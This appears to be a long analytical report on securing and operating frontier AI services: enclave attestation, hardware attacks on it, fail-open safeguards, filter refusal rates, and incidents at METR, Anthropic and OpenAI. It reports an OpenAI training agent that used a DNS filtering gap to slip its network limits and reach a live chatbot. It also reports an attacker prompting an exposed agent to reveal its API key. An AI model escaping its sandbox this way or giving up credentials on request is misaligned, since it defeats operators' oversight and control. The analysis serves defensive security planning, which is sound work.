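A software allowlist names the programs a machine may run and blocks all others. Anthropic uses one on staff devices, mainly to stop less sophisticated malware. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting one on the machines that hold the weights and banning interactive coding there. An engineer then couldn't write a ten-line script to diagnose an outage, because all code would have to be tested and signed first.

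The draft also applies the two-person rule to rooms: two cleared people must be present wherever staff can reach the protected machines. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees per site, before allowing for holidays and illness.

### A second approver at three in the morning

Suppose a provider's whole service fails at 3:00 a.m. By 3:15 the on-call engineer suspects corrupt weight files, but checking them requires a second approver, who is asleep and doesn't answer until 3:30. The service recovers at 3:50, so waiting for approval took up 15 minutes of the 50-minute outage.

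Twelve such nights a year would add three hours of downtime. That is a third of what a 99.9% availability target allows, and more than three times what a 99.99% target allows. If a second engineer is on duty and answers within two minutes, the yearly delay falls to 24 minutes. For a service that earns $1 billion a year, the 156 minutes saved are worth about $300,000, or somewhat less because traffic is lower at night. A company with offices on several continents can get the same benefit more cheaply by asking a colleague who is already awake.

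To see what the delay prevents, assume that each of the 40 engineers has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account to a thief. If one account is enough to reach the weights, the chance that a thief can reach them in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The chance that thieves take over at least two accounts in the same year is 6%. The risk is higher if a single phishing campaign might catch both, but lower because the thief must control both accounts at the same time.

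Tired approvers weaken this protection. If they approve one in five fraudulent requests without reading them properly, an attacker with a single stolen account succeeds 20% of the time. The yearly risk from attacks that use one stolen account is then 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or nearly 8%, which is higher than the risk from two stolen accounts. An approver should therefore see exactly what the engineer wants to do and which outage it relates to.

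Sometimes an engineer needs urgent access and nobody answers the request for approval. Many organisations allow "break-glass" access for such emergencies. A provider might let one engineer in after ten minutes without a reply, close the session after half an hour, record every command where the engineer can't delete it, alert the security team at once, and review the session the next day. An attacker could exploit this by causing an outage at night, when approvers are less likely to reply.

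The review also comes too late to undo a theft, so the damage depends on how much someone can take in half an hour. In the earlier example of a service with 3 TB a day of unused outgoing capacity, a thief could send 62.5 GB. That is 3% of the 2 TB model, or half of a copy already compressed 16-fold, but it is also more than 15 million responses of 4 KB each. A time limit can therefore protect weights fairly well and still be nearly useless for protecting customers' data.

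A safer arrangement lets one engineer perform a few fixed actions alone, such as restarting a server, diverting traffic or returning to the last signed version of the software. None of these lets the engineer read weights or prompts. The provider then needs a second approver only for unusual faults. The government advice in the SL5 draft warns about requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response, but few chatbot outages meet that description.

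### How confidential computing works

An administrator bound by staff rules still has the technical ability to read a server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove that ability. Details vary by manufacturer, but the process is roughly as follows.

1. The processor runs the service's software in an isolated area, called an enclave or a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts whatever the software writes to memory, with a key that stays inside the chip.
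2. As it loads the software, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The software creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key. Its signing key can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
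5. A customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it encrypts the prompt with the public key. In the same way, a server that stores keys can release the one that decrypts the weights.

If an administrator installs a version that also saves prompts to a file, its fingerprint isn't on the list, so it receives no prompts or keys. Editing the attestation doesn't help, because the signature would no longer match. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the technique separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. For example, a customer who rents a machine from Microsoft can rely on Intel to keep Microsoft's staff out.

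Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies the method to AI services. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, says the aim is to protect both the weights and the users' data. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind on ordinary hardware, calls Anthropic's contribution a high-level design. That design is not a description of how Claude runs today.

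### What operators can no longer see or do

Apple and Google have deployed such systems for personal data on phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips, TPUs. Apple first used only its own hardware, but in 2026 it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA and Intel chips.

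| System | What staff can no longer do | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Open a remote shell, attach a debugger, write general logs, or send a chosen user's requests to a chosen server | The chips and the signing of all software |
| Apple, in Google's data centres | The same, and Apple devices reject software that Apple hasn't approved, whoever installs it | Apple approves the software; Google houses the machines |
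| Google | Open a shell on the model servers, or use emergency access to reach user data | The TPUs and the internal system that decides which servers are genuine |

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 100 person-days of work. According to the report, the phone encrypts a request with a public key built into its software. The matching private key stays in a central key store, which decrypts only for a server with a signed, time-limited token. Another central system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

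Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google as a whole. Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to a server that copies users' data. They think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes the data can build a leak into the chip. That argument also applies to Apple's chips, so Apple's claim that not even Apple can see the data is true only if Apple has built what it describes.

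Outsiders can check more of Apple's claim than of Google's. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, and its devices send data only to servers running a version listed in a public log. Google initially published only fingerprints of its programs. A fingerprint lets a researcher confirm that two copies are identical, but not tell what the program does. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, judged Apple's design far better than many others. It noted that the promise to keep no data can hold for answering requests but not for training a model on them.

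Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains by breaking into one server. A user's device encrypts each request so that only a few servers can read it, and a relay run by another company hides the sender's address. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and ten of them can read each request. An attacker who controls one server could then decrypt at most 1% of requests. If someone sends 100 requests, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker can read at least one, but the attacker can't choose whose requests to read and would have to identify the sender from the text.

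Without a shell, engineers have to diagnose faults from logs and measurements specified in advance. They can restart a server, but an Apple server discards its storage keys on every restart, so a restart that clears the fault may also destroy the evidence of what caused it. Even an urgent patch needs a signature and an entry in the public log before devices will accept it, although Apple can publish the full image later. These restrictions probably make some outages longer.

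The checks can also fail. Because Google's tokens expire, a server with a wrong clock could reject genuine ones. Anderson and colleagues found that a malicious app could lock a victim out of the relay by using up the victim's quota of certificates for it. They rated the overall risk as low because it affected availability and not privacy.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that performance with confidential computing is 98% of normal. At that rate, the service with 600 server groups would need about 12 more to handle the same traffic. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so a provider should measure the slowdown on its own traffic. The slowdown is likely to be worst when a lot of data moves between the main processor and the AI chips, such as when the weights are loaded after a restart, because both ends have to encrypt the data.

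Purely mathematical protection is far slower. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so nobody would have to trust the chip. Anderson and colleagues say it is many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else. But *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI risk research institute MIRI, says that producing one slows the model by several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a 20-second response into one that takes five and a half hours.

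### Breaking the hardware for $1,000

In 2025, researchers showed that people with access to a server's motherboard can defeat this protection with a module that costs less than 50 euros. The Belgian university KU Leuven announced the attack, called Battering RAM. The module is an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory chip. SecurityWeek reports that it can go unnoticed there and that it breaks protections from both Intel and AMD. The attack worked on an older type of memory.

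In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000.

The attack exploited a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same scrambled value. When the processor signs an attestation, its software works through a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each group. The attacker records the scrambled value of each entry, then watches which ones the software uses. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. From that number and a single finished signature, the attacker can calculate the permanent signing key.

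Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the server's operating system. A remote hacker may control the operating system but can't attach the module, and a cleaner may get near the machine but be unable to control its software. A hosting company's employee may be able to do both, and confidential computing is supposed to keep such employees out.

An attacker with the stolen key can sign false attestations for any machine. The researchers passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation borrowed from another computer, while their own ran the work unprotected. An attacker may therefore be able to buy a server similar to one in the data centre, extract its key at home, and use that key to make an unprotected machine look genuine, without opening the data centre's own server.

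AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope, as does Intel. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Customers can instead accept attestations only from particular processors in known buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes one way to add this evidence of location. Apple keeps a permanent, public-style ledger of the machines it uses at Google, and for critical components it requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers. A key from a second-hand server would fail the ledger check and probably the two-manufacturer requirement. Neither stops an employee who attaches an interposer to a listed machine and reads its memory directly.

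Some attacks don't need physical access. AMD ties its attestation keys to the version of the chip's internal software to stop a machine with an old, flawed version from passing for an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret the chip uses to calculate these keys. It works at least on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with AMD's current protection. Google's system relies on AMD's protection for its intermediate servers, and NCC Group's review excluded that hardware.

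Confidential computing is still useful against an administrator who has no physical access to the servers but could otherwise read a customer's prompt with one command. It is much weaker against a technician who can open the servers and has an accomplice, so the provider still needs guards, cameras and sealed machines. Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers arrive.

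### What NVIDIA's Blackwell chips lack

Most large models run on specialised AI chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, and the SL5 draft finds several gaps in their protection. Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave to isolate its memory and verify its code. If an attacker breaks the Intel or AMD enclave, as Chuang and colleagues did, the AI chip's protection may fail too. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to isolate its memory and verify its code itself. It would block the rest of the machine from its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before allowing access again. They also want it to resist physical tampering, for example by erasing its secrets when someone opens it.

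Current chips also lack protection against composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. Suppose a chip is allowed to copy blocks of memory and send finished responses to the network. Both operations are necessary, but an attacker who controls their order could copy weights into the space reserved for a response and then send them. Signing each operation doesn't prevent this, because every piece of code is genuine.

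The chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the provider could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the manufacturer's help, but it would make the software more complicated. New hardware features take years, so the draft advises providers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still in design.

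Experts in industry and government broadly support this work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 of them for *AI Security Priorities*. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies.

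### Hiding prompts also hides abuse

A provider that can't read prompts may not notice when customers misuse its model. Within privacy and storage limits, Anthropic runs slower checks on conversations after the responses have gone out. These checks measure how often harmful requests get past the live filters and how often the filters block innocent ones. Anthropic's evidence of distillation came from comparing prompts across thousands of accounts. Apple's system is designed to make both the later checks and the comparisons across accounts impossible.

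The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private systems of this type by mid-2027. It lists as an advantage that a court couldn't force the provider to hand over users' conversations. However, that would also include the conversations of criminals.

Google runs its safety filter inside the protected area, so the filter can block a response without any employee seeing it. To limit heavy use, a separate server checks the device and gives it anonymous tokens. The model's servers can then verify that a request is within the limit but can't identify who sent it. This helps against flooding but doesn't reveal when one person has tried 500 versions of the same forbidden question.

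A provider could go further and let the filter report the worst cases to staff, but false alarms would expose many innocent people. Suppose ten million users each have 50 conversations a week and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would receive 500,000 innocent conversations a week. If the protected software instead counted flags and reported an account only after three in one week, about 190 innocent accounts would be reported. The real number would be higher, because a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger the filter repeatedly. The software would also have to remember each account's count for a week, which breaks Apple's rule that nothing remains after the response.

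Engineers can study some faults without reading users' conversations. Google's system can add a little random noise to the statistics it releases, a technique called differential privacy. An engineer might learn that about 1,200 responses failed in the past hour, but the noise hides whether any particular person's response was among them. When a program crashes, Google removes user data from the crash report as far as possible and requires two people to approve access to what remains.

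Statistics show only what somebody thought to measure. A counter for unexpected alphabets would have quickly caught the bug that put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's responses, but few people would have thought to add one beforehand. Users annoyed by a bug can fill some of the gap by choosing to send the faulty conversation to the provider, but this doesn't help detect abuse, because the users responsible want to hide it.

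Attestation could make monitoring more acceptable to customers. If the monitoring program runs inside the protected area and the provider publishes its code, customers can check before they send anything which conversations it reports, and the provider can't secretly make it report more. But abusers can read the code too. If the limit is three flags a week, for example, they can stop at two and open another account.

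## When a safeguard fails, should the service stop?

Every check between a customer and a model is a program that can crash, lose its connection or respond too late. When that happens, a fail-open system lets requests through and a fail-closed system refuses them. Programmers can make this choice without noticing. Suppose an application follows the rule "if login settings exist, check the user". If somebody mistypes the name of the settings file, the application finds no settings, skips the check and works normally for everyone, including unauthorized users.

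Fail-open faults also tend to last longer. Users complain within minutes when a login system refuses everybody, but nobody complains when it admits everybody. The provider therefore needs its own test, such as a program that sends a request without a valid key every minute and alerts an engineer if the service accepts it.

### A choice for each check

Making every check fail closed would be simplest, but each check would add to the service's downtime. If a request has to pass four checks, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, all four work at once only 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The safeguards alone would then cause 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with under nine for a single check.

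| Check | Harm if it fails open | Harm if it fails closed | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Strangers use the service and may read customers' data | Customers can't get in | Closed, with a short memory of recent logins |
| Rate limiter | One customer can crowd out the rest | A full outage | Open, with a rough limit at each gateway |
| Safety filter | Forbidden requests reach the model | Honest customers get no answer | Closed for the gravest harms, open for minor ones |
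| Monitoring after the response | Abuse goes unnoticed for a while | The service stops, although most responses are harmless | Open for a limited time, with a later check |

The login check should fail closed because a provider can't undo the harm once a stranger has read a private conversation. The gateway can cache each accepted key for 15 minutes, which would keep existing customers connected through a login failure as short as the two Anthropic recorded in August. However, a stolen key might keep working for up to 15 minutes after its owner cancels it.

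A rate limiter usually relies on a shared counter that adds up each customer's requests across all gateways. If the counter breaks, refusing everyone would cause the outage the limiter is supposed to prevent. Each gateway can instead enforce its own share of the limit. With 50 gateways and a limit of 600 requests a minute per customer, each gateway would accept 12 a minute from each customer. A customer still can't exceed 600 in total, but one whose requests all arrive at the same gateway gets only 12.

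A service can keep running for a while without monitoring if the provider stores the conversations and checks them later. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5 customers for 30 days to help study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Checking later is harder when customers forbid storage. For these customers, OpenAI has previewed a system in which software can analyse content that stays on the customer's own infrastructure.

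The delay still needs a limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a limit that OpenAI adopted in August for its own training runs and tests. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

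### How many honest requests does a filter refuse?

A safety filter makes mistakes even when nothing is broken. If it handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it refuses 100,000 legitimate requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, there are 1,000 dangerous requests a day, and a filter that catches 95% of them blocks 950. More than 99% of the blocked requests are then harmless, so a provider can't treat a single block as evidence against a customer.

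Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported that the first version, in early 2025, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It reported that the January 2026 version refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic and added about 1% to computing costs. At 100 million requests a day, the first version would add 380,000 refusals, and the newer one would refuse 50,000 requests. The newer version costs less to run mainly because a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

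Anthropic made these measurements itself, on filters designed mainly to stop help with weapons of mass destruction. The rates don't apply to the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5, which have to distinguish attackers from programmers looking for the same software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately set those filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic gave no refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell how many programmers the filters block.

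Checking what a model does with tools can take more computing than filtering text. To monitor its own models, OpenAI inspects every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing that OpenAI monitors.

The same invented numbers can be used to compare keeping the service open with closing it. If the filter breaks for an hour, about 4.2 million requests arrive, including about 40 dangerous ones the filter would normally catch. If each refusal costs one cent in lost business and wasted time, closing the service for the hour costs about $42,000, or roughly $1,000 for each dangerous request stopped. That is worth paying if the filter blocks help with a biological weapon, but not if it only blocks rude jokes. The calculation probably understates the danger of staying open, because attackers who notice the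 fault will send more requests.

A provider can also avoid the choice by switching to a weaker model. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. After a false alarm, the customer gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. When the filter is down, a provider could send all requests to the weaker model, as long as that model is safe without the filter.

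Customers who buy a filter from another company need to know whether it blocks requests or lets them through unchecked when it fails. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) recorded intermittent failures in a product that detects unsafe topics in requests to AI applications. Cloudflare, which runs a network in front of many websites, didn't say in the notice whether the affected requests had gone through unchecked.

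### The login that failed open at METR

METR, which evaluates AI models, lost an API key through a fail-open fault in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon, and had put a web page for controlling them on the public internet, behind a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application, meaning an AI model wrote the code from the researcher's instructions. A fault silently disabled the login and left the page open to anyone for several days (METR, 2026).

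METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Such lists are public, partly because the organisations that issue encryption certificates log each new certificate. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key and installed a separate key for getting back into the machine.

Over three weeks the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR lost no money because the model's developer had granted the credits for free. But without a bill, METR had no natural limit on usage, and at the time nobody could put a spending limit on a key of this type.

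Staff also missed the theft because it looked like their ordinary work. METR's evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce false rate-limit errors, so staff had learned to ignore those errors. METR's internal dashboard also didn't show every user the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit.

A spending cap of $2,000 a day would have limited the theft to $42,000 over the same three weeks. But it might have stopped a large evaluation on its first morning, unless each researcher had a separate key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Alerts don't interrupt legitimate work, but they stop a theft only if someone acts on them.

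The damage stayed small mainly because METR had already decided to keep unreleased models and confidential information behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to either. The stolen key worked only for models the public could already use. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had got any further.

Once METR had traced the theft to the researcher's machine, it revoked all their access, replaced every key on the machine and wiped their laptop. It also introduced a security review for staff who want to put an application online, and tightened its rules on keeping METR's keys on personal machines.

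### The campaign of May 2026

METR faced a separate series of attacks in early May. It received a warning that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it and might want access to the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search for flaws automatically. They also tried passwords in bulk, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent deceptive messages to staff.

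At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public page for reading transcripts of AI tests. The page was supposed to return only published data, but a bug made unpublished results accessible. METR had also mistakenly put some data from sensitive models in the database. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR took the interface offline and paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same interface in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw.

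After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services and blocked internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. An evaluator can do this much more easily than a company whose customers pay for availability. But the shutdown didn't fix the flaw. METR took the faulty interface down at the start and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. A shutdown gives staff time to look for a fault, but they can waste it if they have no list of what to check before restoring each service.

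METR now runs its public applications on infrastructure separate from its internal systems, so it should be able to shut down one without the other the next time a safeguard fails.

### Why did Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from everyone?

A month later, all users of a commercial model lost access to it because of a dispute over a safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and hosts, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

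*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to the US treasury secretary on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the government ordered Anthropic to stop providing both models to foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad.

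Axios cited an unnamed source at Anthropic who described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that day demanding that the company take down both models within 90 minutes. That deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Accounts of that day often include the 90-minute deadline, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, attributes it to Anthropic, but the company didn't mention it in its statement that evening or in its longer account of 30 June.

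Anthropic publicly gave a different reason for cutting off everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Excluding people by location wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy of the order, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or make them available to a foreign national in the United States. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't normally cover remote access to a model, so the order's legal basis was doubtful.

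Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood the cause to be the jailbreak, which it said essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of programs and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and in one case had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, so she was not fully independent.

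Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem. An official also said that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this technique gave an attacker little that was new. They can't rule out a worse technique, and Anthropic had written that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That possibility might justify close monitoring, but Anthropic objected that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

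Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide on 1 July. Customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised them only that access would return as quickly as possible. Direct users went without the model for about 18 days, as much downtime as a 99.9% availability target allows in 49 years.

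Before the service returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during routine programming. Honest users therefore lost some availability twice, first when the service was withdrawn and again when the new filter was added.

### Preparing to shut down only a part

Anthropic could already restrict access in some ways. It turned off two models and left all its others running, and it could also exclude a single organisation. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked it to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had done so quickly. But it had no ready way to exclude users by nationality, and no engineer can add one in an evening for a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

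A provider can prepare by recording facts about each account, such as the organisation behind it, its country, and whether anyone has verified these. In an emergency, it can keep serving the accounts that clearly meet the new rule and stop serving the rest. If verified businesses send 40% of requests, the provider can keep handling up to 40% of its requests.

This wouldn't have fully solved the problem in June, because an American company can employ foreign engineers. The provider would have needed the company to promise to keep those engineers away from the model. The law firm Steptoe points out that, in the extreme case, global firms might have to decide which tools their staff may use based on citizenship rather than role.

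Checking the nationality of every user would be worse. It would create a store of identity documents that thieves could steal, and it would drive away people who only want help with an email. It seems more sensible to offer verification to business customers who can't tolerate an interruption.

Other switches can disable particular capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each type of work before allowing it to resume. A commercial provider could likewise disable web access for a suspect model but still let it answer questions from text alone. An insurer could still use the model to summarise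 a claim letter, but a customer whose agent books flights would lose the service.

Staff also need to know how serious a problem has to be before they use a switch. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
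- how little effort an attack needs
- how easily others can find the technique

If Anthropic's description is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for what it added to existing tools. It might score high for ease, since a plain request seems to have been enough. The scale doesn't measure how many honest users would lose the service, so a provider would have to weigh that separately before deciding whether to suspend a whole model, one feature or a few accounts.

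Switches that nobody uses can break unnoticed. A provider can try each one on a test copy of the service, and should check that the traffic it meant to keep still gets through.

### Did OpenAI's September pause affect customers?

OpenAI shut down part of its activity in September 2026 after an agent in a training run got past its network limits. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent asked the chatbot a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

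The monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop didn't trigger, so in effect it failed open. Staff were slow to step in, ending the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert fell under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, that was five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It would resume after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had tried again to break the system. Inference means running a model to get responses, so this wording could cover a paying customer's agent that searches the web.

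OpenAI probably kept serving customers during the pause it announced in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI restarted training and "internal inference" on 1 October, and doesn't mention any restored service for customers. OpenAI had also described its August pause as narrower than a halt to all customer-facing products. But the September announcement made no explicit exception for customers, so a business couldn't have told from it whether agents that depended on the paused models would still work the next day. A notice of a partial shutdown should list which products continue.

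### What customers can prepare

Customers experienced the withdrawal of Fable 5 as an ordinary outage with no repair time. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". Extra data centres, which protect against accidental outages, would not have helped because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

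The usual advice is to have a second model ready. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz, another Indian technology company, recommends a layer of software between a company's applications and the models, so that staff can change providers in one place. Staff first have to find out where the company uses each model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises checking model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour. An alias is a general name, such as "latest", that the provider can point at a different model. A program that requests Fable 5 by its exact name stops working when the model becomes unavailable, while one that uses an alias may switch to a model that nobody has tested for the job.

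The right backup depends on which failure the customer wants to guard against. A model from another company protects against a fault at Anthropic. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so a backup as capable as the withdrawn model may not protect against another government order. A somewhat weaker model is safer against such an order. Amit Relan of mFilterIt, an Indian company that detects online fraud, wants companies to build AI systems domestically, which would remove their dependence on a foreign provider but leave them to secure their own servers.

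A weaker model also makes more mistakes, and a customer can measure how many in advance. Suppose an insurer summarises 10,000 claim letters a day, and a test on old letters shows serious errors in 2% of summaries from its usual model and 5% from the backup. Switching would add 300 bad summaries a day. The insurer could accept the extra errors for small claims and have people read the letters about large ones. If it has staff to read only 500 letters a day, it should decide beforehand which ones they will read.

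Providers need a similar plan for their own fallback models. If Fable 5 handled 30% of Anthropic's requests and Opus 4.8 the other 70%, moving everything to Opus 4.8 would raise that model's load by 43%. The machines that had run Fable 5 could handle the extra requests, but only after loading Opus 4.8's weights. Until then, Anthropic would have to refuse some requests, including some from customers who had never used Fable 5.

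## Should the most capable models be on public endpoints at all?

The government's order kept Fable 5 from customers for 18 days in June, but a provider can also choose not to offer a model to the public. The table lists five access arrangements, from widest to narrowest. An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network.

| Arrangement | Who can send prompts | Adversaries it removes | Adversaries it leaves |
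|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Anyone with an email address and a payment card | People without an account | Abusive customers, including those with false names |
| Verified identity | People and companies whose documents the provider has checked | Casual abusers and most mass-produced fake accounts | Front companies, thieves of verified accounts, customers who pass the check and then misuse the model |
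| Selected customers | Up to a few hundred organisations that the provider has chosen | Nearly all strangers | Dishonest staff at customers and suppliers, and thieves who steal their logins |
| Internal use only | Employees and the AI agents that work for them | All customers, and with them distillation through customer accounts | Employees, the host's staff, intruders in the company's network, the model itself |
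| Air-gapped network | Approved staff in guarded rooms | Intruders who need an internet connection to the machines | Insiders, corrupt suppliers, states with physical access, poisoned data, the model itself |

State services and the provider's own employees remain a danger under all five options, though an air gap makes their work much harder. The choice among open sign-up, verified identity and selected customers mainly affects who can misuse the model through prompts, and has less effect on whether someone can steal the weights.

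### Mythos Preview and its public twin

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

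On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. A week later, and nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, to the public. A later Anthropic product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model.

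Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos now control what a customer may ask, but they don't keep the weights off machines that serve the public. Someone who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5.2 would have the model behind Mythos 5.2 and could run it without Anthropic's filters. Mythos Preview was safer in this respect because it wasn't served on any public endpoint. But partners could use it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so even a release to some 50 organisations depended on the staff and security of three hosting companies.

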